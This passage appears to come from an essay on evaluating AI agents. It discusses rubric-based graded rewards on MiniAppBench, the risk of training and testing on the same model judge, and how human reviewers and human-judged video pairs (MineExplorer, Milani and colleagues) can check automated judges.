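The rubric seems to be useful because it is detailed. On MiniAppBench, a separate benchmark with its own scoring, the model passed 26.9% of tasks before this training. Rewarding the model only when it met every requirement left the pass rate at 27.0%. The graded reward raised it to 33.0%, and using the judge's notes to focus learning on the faulty parts of the code raised it to 41.3%.

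This weakens the old argument that fuzzy tasks can't be scored automatically. If a model can apply a rubric, nobody has to write a program that recognises a good application. But Shah's point still holds in the other direction, because the score was immediately used as a training reward. A developer who trains on one judge needs a different judge for testing.

The user contributes only the original request. Suppose someone asks for a quiz without saying whether it should show the answers after each question or at the end. The expansion step chooses one, the rubric requires it, and the model in training receives the choice in its instructions. The model never has to detect that the request left this open, so it gets better at meeting a specification but doesn't learn to find out what the user wants. A user who wanted the other version would get an application with a perfect score and the wrong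 behaviour. The penalties also assume that visual flaws matter little, and a user who cares mainly about appearance would disagree.

Other substitutes involve people at a different stage. Ryu and colleagues used human judgment once, to choose a fixed criterion that a tester can apply to any number of agents. In *MineExplorer* (2026), models assemble test tasks by combining simple ones from a pool of 1,497, and human reviewers throw out the combinations that don't work. Reviewers can catch impossible tasks this way, but they don't specify what a good result would look like.

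Milani and colleagues recommend using automated judges for quick feedback during development and human judges for the final evaluation. Their dataset could also help check a model judge, by showing it pairs of videos from 2022 and comparing its choices with the human ones. Overall agreement would be a poor measure, because a model could get many of the pairs right just by telling expert players from agents that bump into trees. NotYourRL's 80% accuracy was not very informative for the same reason. Close pairs are a better test, and the human judges themselves called about 44% of the comparisons on animal pens and houses a draw.
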